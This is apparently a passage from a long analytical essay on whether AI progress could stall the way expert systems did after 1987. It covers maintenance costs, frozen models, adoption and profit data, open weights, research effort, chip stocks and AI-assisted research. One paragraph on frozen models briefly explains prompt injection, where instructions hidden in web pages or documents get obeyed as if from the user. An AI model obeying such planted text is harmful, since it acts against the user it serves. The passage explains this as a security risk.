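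XCON needed so much maintenance because DEC kept changing its computers. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed every year, and gives an estimate of as many as 6,000 rules at its largest. If the rules changed at the same rate, DEC had to rewrite about 50 a week. Changing one rule could also upset others, because even in the 1980 version an average rule could lead directly to any of three more.

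Neglecting the rules would have done damage quickly. If one component in a hundred had changed since anybody last updated its rules, and changed components turned up in orders at random, an order for 90 components would have had about a 60 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^90) of including at least one of them.

DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems in 1989. Even at $150,000 each, a generous guess for the time, they would have cost less than $9 million a year. If DEC's claims about its savings were even roughly true, the maintenance was well worth the money. But most companies could not spread the cost over tens of thousands of orders, as DEC did. A firm that used an expert system for a few hundred decisions a year still needed some of the same scarce specialists and saved far less.

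### How expert systems survived

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced what became of early commercial systems. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill found that most of the short-lived systems ended for reasons other than technical or economic failure. Users never accepted some systems, developers left, companies changed their priorities, or nobody managed the handover from development to maintenance. Fenollosa's argument doesn't consider that a useful program can disappear because the people who understood it have left.

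*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of only 440 expert systems in use. That is surely an undercount, because companies don't publish papers about most of their software, but it suggests that the industry had few established users to rely on.

The expert-system technique lasted better than the individual programs. In 1993, six years after the Lisp machine market collapsed, AT&T was extending a new expert system called PROSE to more of its telephone equipment. Preparing a factory order for one product had taken seven to fourteen days, and PROSE could do it at the push of a button. Its designers had learned from XCON to keep product knowledge separate from the rest of the program, which made that knowledge easier to change.

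Haigh recounts in another column for Communications of the ACM that other rule-based programs carried on as business logic or business rules, and that rule-based automation became central to network security. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, mentions successes in credit decisions at American Express and in airline scheduling. Neuron Data, one of the smaller expert-system vendors, became part of Fair Isaac, which sold rules engines. Drools, a free rules engine with a new version in April 2026, still matches rules to data with an improved form of the Rete algorithm, which McDermott cited in 1980.

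XCON's own rules, however, were worthless to anyone who didn't sell DEC computers. A general-purpose language model is useful to almost any company, so companies other than its first owner have a reason to keep it running.

### A language model that nobody improves

A language model's parameters, or weights, are stored in a file, and the same software will compute the same probabilities from them in ten years. Much of what a model has learned goes out of date slowly. Grammar, arithmetic and the usual form of a business letter will hardly change in a decade, whereas XCON's knowledge was mostly about one company's current products.

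**Facts go out of date.** A model's knowledge ends at about the date its developer finished collecting training text. In an interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, OpenAI's Adam Fry recalls that ChatGPT once had no newer information and would answer that a question was past its training date. He says that users first came to it for help with writing and code, but over the past year have increasingly asked about people, products, money and health, where they need current facts. An out-of-date model would therefore disappoint more of its users now than two years ago.

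Retrieval makes up for much of a model's outdated knowledge. A search program finds relevant passages on the web or in a company's files and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. Somebody still has to maintain the search index, and longer inputs cost more to process. Retrieval helps less with skills than with facts. A model can look up one changed function in a programming language, but it will struggle to write good code in a language that didn't exist when its developer trained it.

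Fine-tuning, which means further training on a fairly small set of examples, is better for teaching a new style or procedure. It is an unreliable way to add thousands of new facts and can weaken the model's existing abilities. For a broader update, an owner can continue pretraining on recent text. Training on 1 per cent as much text as the original run used takes about 1 per cent as much computing power. The owner would also have to repeat some of the later training and testing, but the total cost would still be far below that of a new frontier model. By contrast, DEC had to replace nearly half of XCON's product knowledge by hand every year.

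**Connections to other software break.** An agent that books flights through an airline's website may fail when the airline redesigns the site. Programmers can usually fix the connection, as they do for other software, without changing the model's weights. If the model has to use unfamiliar commands, they can describe the commands in its input or fine-tune it. But this work continues for as long as the agent is in use, and a company that has dismissed its AI staff will not do it. The expert systems Gill studied fell out of use in these circumstances.

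A model that never changes becomes less secure over time, because attackers can keep testing it until they find something that works. With open weights, they can do so privately on their own computers. Weaknesses in the model itself are harder to remove than flaws in the software that runs it, which engineers can patch. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Fine-tuning and outside filters block known attacks but not all new ones. Retrieval increases the risk because it brings more text from strangers into the model's input. An old model might remain good for summarising a company's own documents long after it became too risky to let it read email and make payments.

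**Running the model costs money.** A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes. Most AI chips can't hold that much, so the model's owner needs several working together. Engineers can reduce the cost by storing the weights less precisely, writing faster software or buying newer chips, even if the model's answers don't improve.

The cost per token depends just as much on how busy the chips are. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 20 million tokens an hour. If it is always busy, a million tokens cost $1, but a company that uses it only 5 per cent of the time pays $20 per million. Most customers would therefore still want a hosting company that pools their requests, and would depend on it staying in business.

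### How many people use AI now

OpenAI told journalists on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, including both consumers and business seats (IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026, relaying a Bloomberg report). About one user in twelve was therefore paying, and weekly users had risen from 100 million three years earlier.

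Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT had added 200 million weekly users in two months. The growth may have slowed since, because OpenAI was already citing 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. All of these figures come from the company. They also cover a period when it kept improving its models, so they are poor evidence of how long people would keep using a model that had stopped improving.

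Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely, mostly because researchers ask different questions. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses with employees whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the share that had, which rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early autumn 2026. Willison (2026) breaks the results down by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and notes that in November 2025 the Bureau widened its question from AI in producing goods or services to AI in any business function, so the older, much lower figures are not comparable with the new ones.

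The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) instead uses payment records from Ramp, a provider of company cards and expense software. The records show actual spending, but they leave out the use of free chatbots, and Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026).

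| What researchers measured | Businesses covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | All US businesses with employees, September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Same question, average of six surveys | US businesses with 250 or more employees, to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Paid for an AI product (Ramp) | Ramp's data on US businesses, September 2026 | More than half |
| Actively use AI (survey of executives) | US, UK, German and Australian firms, early 2026 | 69% |

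The Census figure is the best one to follow in a stall because the Bureau asks a large sample of firms the same question every two weeks. But the Bureau counts a firm where one person used AI to draft one letter the same as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI, so the amount of AI use could fall a long way before the figure moved much.

### Whether it has raised profits

The evidence that companies benefit from AI is weaker than the evidence that they use it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year. The share reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 per cent. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their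 firms over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed used AI themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. How much of that gain would survive a stall depends on whether they expect it to come from existing models or better ones, which the survey doesn't distinguish. If firms are still learning to use existing models, the gains could arrive even if capability stopped growing, much as factories took decades to learn to use electric motors well. If executives are counting on better models, a stall would remove the reason for many current projects.

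Sceptics often cite a more dramatic figure, the 95 per cent of generative AI pilots that Senator reports as failing. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025). The NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They reported that 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated a specialised AI tool, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had put one into production.

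So the 95 per cent consists mostly of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 75 per cent failed to reach production. Many more organisations, about 40 per cent, deployed general-purpose chatbots. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers looked for a measurable financial return about six months after a pilot, which is early for a large company. The study is reasonable evidence that specialised tools were hard to introduce in early 2025, but it provides little evidence about whether companies would abandon the tools they already use.

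### What open weights add

If a developer offers a model only through its own service, customers lose access when the developer switches it off. That could happen in a bankruptcy, though creditors would probably try to sell a model with paying users. A solvent company can also retire an old model to free chips for a newer one. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, and customers who use a hosted copy can move to another host if theirs fails.

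Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s owned their rules and their copies of the software, so they could keep running the programs if the vendor went bankrupt. But the rules ran only on one vendor's shell, and sometimes only on one vendor's machine, so moving them elsewhere meant rewriting them. By contrast, many companies can host the same open-weight model, on chips that they also use for other work.

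How much capability this preserves depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, but a clear gap remained in September 2026, when Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by Xiaomi's account, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap may be wider in practice than on benchmarks, since developers can train models to do well on familiar kinds of test.

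A stall would probably narrow the gap between open and closed models. The best closed models would barely be improving, so open developers might catch up within a year or two if they could pay for a few more training runs. That would be good for customers and bad for companies like Anthropic, which charge more because their models are better. Open weights would help keep models in use, but they would also deepen the fall in investment as customers switched to cheaper hosts and the price war that Marcus predicts got worse.

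Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. Part of this decline came from better chips and software, which would keep improving for some time after a stall. Much of it came from new, smaller models that matched older, larger ones, and those cost money to train. Even if the cost of running a frozen model fell by only 30 per cent a year, after five years it would be about a sixth of what it is today.

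### Who would pay for the next open model

Open weights protect the models that already exist. New open models need funding from the same sources as closed ones, and often from less reliable sources, because a developer that gives away its weights has less to sell. Xiaomi funds its models from its phone and car business, and Alibaba from online shopping and cloud computing. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has relied on venture capital. In a recession, a parent company could easily decide to stop funding free models, and start-ups would lose their investors just as their closed rivals did. Governments might step in, but for their own reasons and with their own conditions.

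If nobody did, users would be left with the last open models released before the money ran out, which would age in the ways described above. Keeping them current would cost much less than training a frontier model. A large hosting company could afford to continue pretraining on recent text every year or so, repair the worst security weaknesses and test the result.

A hosting company that updated an open-weight model would have less reason to publish the new weights, because its competitors could then use the update without paying for it. Companies do share the cost of some free software, including the Linux operating system, because each of them needs it and none makes its money by selling it. A hosting company, however, makes its money by selling access to models, so it might well keep the improved version to itself, and its customers would be renting a closed model again.

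## Whether more researchers and more computing power would speed recovery

People can keep using old models during a stall, but the stall lasts until researchers find a way to build better ones. The field has far more researchers and vastly more computing power than in 1987. Which would help more depends on what is missing when progress stops.

After 1987, AI mainly lacked computing power. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had already described backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Backpropagation trains a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, by working backwards from each error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Developers still train language models this way. But the method needs a great deal of data and computing power, and the computer vision breakthrough that convinced the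 rest of the field came only in 2012. If chips doubled in power every two years, they improved about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012. More researchers might have refined the method sooner, but they would still have lacked the computing power available in 2012.

### How many more researchers there are

American universities awarded fewer than 500 doctorates in computer science a year in the mid-1980s and now award more than 2,000. The number of people working on AI has almost certainly grown faster, because a larger share of computer scientists now choose AI, China trains many of its own, and many AI engineers have no doctorate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

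Counting papers would be a worse guide. According to Senator, AAAI's conference on applications accepted 30 papers about systems in use in 1989 and nine in 2025, even though companies use far more AI now.

More researchers could shorten a stall. If each researcher has the same small chance each year of finding the idea that ends it, four times as many researchers would cut the average wait to a quarter, so a search that once took 25 years would take about six. The benefit could be smaller if ideas are harder to find now, if researchers are all pursuing the same approaches, or if many of them leave when funding falls.

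### Harder ideas

Economists have measured the first problem in other industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a model in which growth is the product of two terms:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. Doubling chip density on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher's productivity must have fallen by about 94 per cent, or roughly 7 per cent a year over four decades. If AI ideas had become harder to find at that pace since the mid-1980s, a workforce four times as large would now be advancing the field at less than a quarter of the old rate. AI is clearly advancing faster than that, but much of the difference is due to computing power.

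For AI itself, economists usually write the model in terms of algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If R is research effort, then

yearly gain in A = k × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When research effort (R) grows steadily, efficiency (A) eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues put this ratio at about 1, because their best estimates are that efficiency and research effort both triple every year.

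The table uses the simplest case that fits, λ = β = 1, and starts in a year when efficiency triples.

| Research effort | Efficiency after five years | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 243 times today's | 2.1 years |
| Quadruples at once, then stays level | 23 times | 2.0 years |
| Stays at today's level | 6.5 times | 8.2 years |
| Halves, then stays level | 3.7 times | 16.4 years |

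Going by these figures, growth in the workforce matters more than its size. If the field kept all its researchers through a stall but added none, the next tenfold gain would take four times as long as it does now. Part of today's fast progress comes from companies hiring and buying chips at a rate that no industry can keep up for long, and they would be most likely to stop during a stall.

The model describes steady improvement of a known method, though, so it is little help in estimating how long the field would wait for a different one. Finding a different method may depend more on a few people with an unpopular idea than on the total number of researchers.

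### Crowding into one method

If nearly everyone works on language models, most of the extra researchers add little to the search for an alternative. Senator counted 264 AAAI papers with language models in the title in 2025, up from one in 2022, but these were only about 9 per cent of the roughly 3,000 papers accepted for the main programme in 2025.

Searching titles for keywords misses many papers on a topic. In 1983, AAAI put 19 papers in its expert-systems category, and Senator found the word "expert" in the titles of only six. If titles undercounted language-model papers by the same proportion in 2025, about 830 papers were about language models, or more than a quarter of the programme. Money is even more concentrated in language models, since the companies that hire the most researchers sell them.

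Even so, the field has grown enough that many people still work on something other than language models. If it is four times as large as it was in the mid-1980s and three-quarters of it works on language models, the remaining quarter is as large as the whole field was then. An extremely large share of researchers would have to work on language models for fewer people to be exploring alternatives than in 1987.

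Researchers kept crowding into one approach even after the bust of the 1980s. By 1990, expert systems had fallen out of favour and papers on case-based reasoning dominated the AAAI conference. Case-based reasoning programs solve a problem by finding a similar one from the past and adapting its solution. The idea was sensible, but it contributed almost nothing to ending the winter.

### Where neural networks survived

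The methods that ended the AI winter came mostly from people whom the leading AI laboratories ignored. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 how few patterns a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise, and the main AI textbooks of the 1980s left neural networks out. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, according to Haigh's history of the boom in Communications of the ACM.

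Researchers kept working under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, often in engineering schools. Rumelhart worked in psychology. Hinton soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence, and made Canada the centre of the work. At Bell Labs, a group that included Yann LeCun and later Yoshua Bengio trained networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. In 1996 the computer company NCR built this technology into its cheque-reading machines.

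IBM began its speech research because smaller computers were taking customers from its mainframes in the 1970s, and it wanted a new job that only a mainframe could do. To guess the words in a recording, Fred Jelinek's group used statistics on which words tend to follow others. This required far more electronic text than anyone had published. The group found most of it in IBM's legal department, which had transcribed 100 million words of documents while defending the company against antitrust suits. By about 1992 this statistical approach had displaced hand-written rules in language research. Today's language models also begin their training by predicting the next word in a large body of text.

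One important line of work did come from within AI. Judea Pearl, an expert on search, spent the mid-1980s developing networks that represent beliefs as probabilities and update them with new evidence. His book appeared in 1988, early in the winter, and within a few years many leading AI researchers adopted its approach.

The outsiders all had funders who didn't care about the reputation of expert systems. IBM wanted to sell mainframes, the Postal Service wanted its mail sorted, and Canadian universities did not depend on DARPA. The outsiders also needed little enough that a single company or department could pay for their work.

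Some of these conditions still hold. Google and Microsoft earn most of their money from advertising and software, as IBM did from mainframes, so they could fund unfashionable research through a bust if they chose to. Makers of robots, medicines and cars want particular problems solved and wouldn't mind which method solved them. More countries do serious AI research now than in 1987.

But refuges for researchers would be harder to find in one respect. A neural-network researcher in 1990 could truthfully claim to be doing something quite different from the failed expert systems. Today, language models, image recognition and most robotics use the same family of methods and are all called AI, so investors who had lost money on language models might not distinguish between them. The large companies' laboratories, the obvious successors to Bell Labs, also belong to the firms with the most to lose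 from a stall.

### Who would leave

Established professors mostly stayed in AI after 1987, while the number of openings for students and postdocs shrank. Today's field is more exposed to a loss of funding because so many of its researchers work for companies, where they don't have tenure and can lose their jobs within a week. Senator attributes their move out of universities to commercial interest and to the infrastructure that large models require.

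The boom of the 1980s had also drawn in people with little background in the field. Haigh describes a job market in which a few months of AI experience guaranteed well-paid work. These people left easily, and the field lost little expertise when they did. Others changed direction for intellectual reasons. Terry Winograd, whose program for discussing a table of toy blocks had been the most famous in AI, came to criticize his own work and began studying how people use computers.

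Leaving the field may be less final now than it was in the 1980s. A Lisp programmer who moved to databases in 1989 had to learn new tools and had little reason to stay practiced with the old ones. An engineer who left a language-model company for a bank would probably use the same programming language, the same chips and perhaps the same models, and could come back when hiring resumed.

Fewer people would also enter the field, but this loss would take longer to appear. A doctorate takes about five years, so if universities cut doctoral places in 2028, the number of new researchers would hardly change until 2033. For the same reason, renewed funding would take years to produce more researchers.

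### How Lisp machines lost

Some of the computing power in the 1980s boom came from hardware that hardly anyone outside AI wanted. Most AI researchers wrote in Lisp, and Lisp programs often have to check what kind of value they have before using it. On an ordinary computer, these checks could make a simple addition take five times as long. Lisp machines did the checks and the addition at the same time. They also came with excellent programming tools and were among the first computers designed for a single user.

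MIT researchers built the first Lisp machines in the 1970s and sold about 25 of them for around $50,000 each. Two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., grew out of their laboratory, and Texas Instruments and Xerox joined the market. Perhaps 7,000 machines existed by 1988.

That was too few to compete with Sun and Apollo, which sold general-purpose workstations to engineers of every kind. According to Senator, the makers of Lisp machines could not keep up because their customer base was much smaller. If designing a new processor costs $20 million, for example, a company that sells 2,000 machines has to recover $10,000 from each, while one that sells 100,000 needs only $200. The larger company can charge less, design the next processor sooner and still make more money. Before long, cheap desktop computers could run Lisp faster than Lisp machines could.

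The collapse of the Lisp machine market ruined the manufacturers but did little harm to research. A laboratory that replaced its Lisp machines with Sun workstations got more computing power for its money. Throughout the winter, millions of people with no interest in AI bought computers for offices and homes, and their purchases paid for the faster chips that neural networks needed.

AI chips, by contrast, sell in such large numbers that no maker of general-purpose computers is likely to overtake them through volume. But AI companies now pay for much of the improvement in advanced chips. If they stopped buying, these chips would improve more slowly, and there is no obvious larger group of customers to replace them the way office workers did in the 1980s.

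### If nobody bought another AI chip

A few large technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, and universities own very few. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave buy chips with borrowed money and rent them out. In a bust, these firms' chips would pass to creditors or stronger rivals, who would still want to rent them out for whatever they could get.

Most of these chips can do other work. Nvidia's descend from graphics processors, and scientists use them to simulate weather, molecules and airflow over a wing. The newest ones devote much of their capacity to arithmetic with very few digits, which suits neural networks but is too imprecise for many simulations. Google's chips are more specialised. The large companies also need AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos. Together, these uses would probably occupy only part of the stock that companies have bought for language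 models.

The chips lose value mainly because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity. Without a new generation to compete against, an old chip would stay useful longer, although a glut would lower its rental price. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts, and might use 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. An owner with idle chips and a building already paid for would gain by renting out the chips for little more than that.

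How long the existing stock of chips would last depends on its age. Epoch AI estimated in its newsletter that the capacity added each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, 60 per cent of all capacity is less than a year old. The table shows how much capacity would still be running if buying stopped and every chip failed or was retired at the same age.

| Years after buying stops | Capacity left if chips last four years | Capacity left if chips last six years |
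|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 98% |
| 3 | 62% | 94% |
| 4 | None | 84% |
| 5 | None | 60% |
| 6 | None | None |

Real chips would not all fail at the same age, so the decline would be smoother. Owners could also repair some chips and take parts from others. Still, because most of the stock is new, researchers would keep nearly all of today's computing power for two or three years if chip purchases stopped completely, and would then lose it quickly. A complete stop is unlikely, and even modest purchases would extend that period.

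Chips left idle by a stall would help researchers test unusual ideas. But these chips are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what today's neural networks do, so a successor that needed a very different kind of calculation would benefit much less.

A developer with a fixed stock of chips could also put more computing power into training by pausing its experiments. In 2024 only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power went into final training runs, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that ratio, a developer could train a model with up to ten times as much computing power. But training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the increase would make up for only about a year and a half of normal growth.

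### Whether better algorithms need ever more computing power

A fixed stock of chips would matter less if researchers could keep finding ways to get more out of it, and their record so far seems encouraging. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where that gain came from. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Their effects also overlapped, so the total gain was 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, including the one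 from changing to the modern type of network.

They then compared the modern transformer with the older LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage directly. The researchers trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly easy standard, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, gave a factor of 352 for an early transformer.

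A second change also helped more at larger scale. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting the balance cut the computing power needed by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. For a model trained with very little computing power, they estimate the total gain from better algorithms at perhaps 20 times.

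The factor of 352 relies on a long extrapolation from small models, so a modest error in the slope would change it greatly. When the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the total. They did not test changes to training data, and the period they studied ends before reinforcement learning became important. Even so, the experiments suggest that much of the progress that forecasters attributed to better algorithms came from growth in computing power. If that growth stopped, transformers would keep their advantage over LSTMs, but the advantage would no longer increase.

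The same result makes it harder for researchers to find a replacement for the transformer. An idea that beats the existing method only at large scale looks ordinary, or even worse than that method, in a small experiment. A university researcher with a few chips could have the right successor and abandon it.

#### A forecast for slower growth in computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Their reasoning runs as follows:

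1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Efficiency improves through experiments, which need computing power, and gets harder to improve as it rises.
3. In the long run, efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute.
4. From 2019 to 2025, computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates. The simplest relationship that fits is a power law, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

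They checked part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. After adjusting for how well each model balanced its size and training data, they found that a single slope explained about 95 per cent of the variation within families. The largest models fell slightly below the line.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. On that path, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. Adding human researchers to their model changes the results little, because halving the growth of computing power still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent.

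A year later, some evidence counts against the forecast. In one version, allowing for diminishing returns to computing power delayed the date at which models could do week-long tasks by seven years. By November 2026, the best models were reportedly already finishing such tasks. METR also attributed Anthropic's recent speed-up mostly to the use of AI in research, not to faster growth in computing power. Whitfill and colleagues had explicitly assumed that AI would not speed up research in this way. Their model may still be a fair guide to a stall in which AI gives researchers little help.

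#### Cheap inventions

There is also good evidence that researchers can invent without huge resources. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the original experiments behind each. About half would have been possible with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, although some of those required many chips for a short time.

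The transformer took little computing power to develop. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper used 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 GPU running at 40 per cent of its top speed could do in a little over a day.

His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the computation needed to find out what works. They also count a minor adjustment the same as the transformer. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 operations in 2028.

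An invention can take little computing power, as Barnett describes, and still need much more to produce its full gains, as Gundlach describes. Inventing the transformer took eight chips, but getting its full benefit took years of growing budgets. In a stall, the existing stock of chips would be more than enough to try new ideas and enough to test the best of them at today's scale. But it would not provide the growth in computing power that multiplied the transformer's advantage after 2017. A successor would have to be much better on existing computers, or its full benefit would depend on investors paying for new ones.

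### AI systems as researchers

The 1980s had nothing comparable to today's use of AI in AI research. Douglas Lenat hoped that Cyc, his collection of everyday knowledge, would one day extend itself by reading and invent its own problem-solving methods, but people had to keep adding to it.

Developers now report that their models do much of the work. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company also says that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' research choices with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing going to its own coding agents had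 grown 100-fold in six months.

These are weak measures of research. More code can just mean longer programs for the same tasks, and OpenAI's figure measures its spending on agents, which may not match what they achieve. People also misjudge their own productivity. A METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and in METR's more recent survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure.

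If AI could improve itself fast enough, a stall would end without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues worked out what that would take. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. For progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or computing power, each trip around this loop has to return more than it started with:

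return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. The middle term must then be more than 0.15, meaning each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's fourfold gain is accurate and is spread evenly over those 16 points, each point multiplies output by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9 per cent. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, gives 4.4 per cent a point. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the loop falls short even with it, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Anthropic's figure being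 accurate. However, the paper also says the effect is getting stronger, and an average over more than a year could hide a recent rise. The first term, the return to research, is also uncertain. If it were 1.7 instead of 1, a 9 per cent effect would be nearly enough.

METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but Anthropic was still hiring and adding chips at the time. The finding therefore does not settle whether progress would have sped up without more staff and chips, as it would have to in a self-sustaining loop.

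A loop that falls short would still help in a stall, much as a single large increase in staff would. Models that had stopped improving would keep assisting researchers, but the amount of help would not grow each year. If the fourfold gain were real and applied to all research, it would correspond to the row of the earlier table in which effort quadruples once and efficiency rises 23-fold in five years. The actual gain would be smaller, because research also needs chips for experiments, and the AI systems would compete for them.

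It also matters which problems AI can help with. AI does best on problems where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would have to come from the other step.

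If a stall came from wasteful code, today's models might end it quickly. If it came from a shortage of good data or from the limits of transformers, researchers would need the kind of judgment that the models are worst at. Even without that judgment, Cunningham and colleagues note, a system trying only to raise a benchmark score might happen to find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

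## Whether governments would replace lost private money

Governments set up four large AI programmes in the 1980s, when they feared losing the lead to Japan, but none of them prevented the winter. Optimists expect a similar fear, now between the United States and China, to make governments pay for chips and researchers if private investors stop.

### Four programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its goal was to build computers that used many processors at once to reason by logic and could work out what a user wanted without detailed programming. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

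This fairly modest project frightened much richer countries. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested heavily in expert systems. According to Haigh's history of the boom, published in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum had also co-founded three companies, so he was asking for public money for a technology he sold.

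DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost just over $1 billion, according to Roland and Shiman. The agency wanted to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think by improving chips, parallel computers and AI software together. Its director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would fund only products, so DARPA promised a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles.

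Britain started the Alvey programme in 1983. The government paid £200 million and industry £150 million, according to Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986). Much of the money went to chips and software engineering. Researchers called the AI part "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" to avoid any association with Lighthill's attack, Georghiou (2018) recalls in *To every thing there is a season*.

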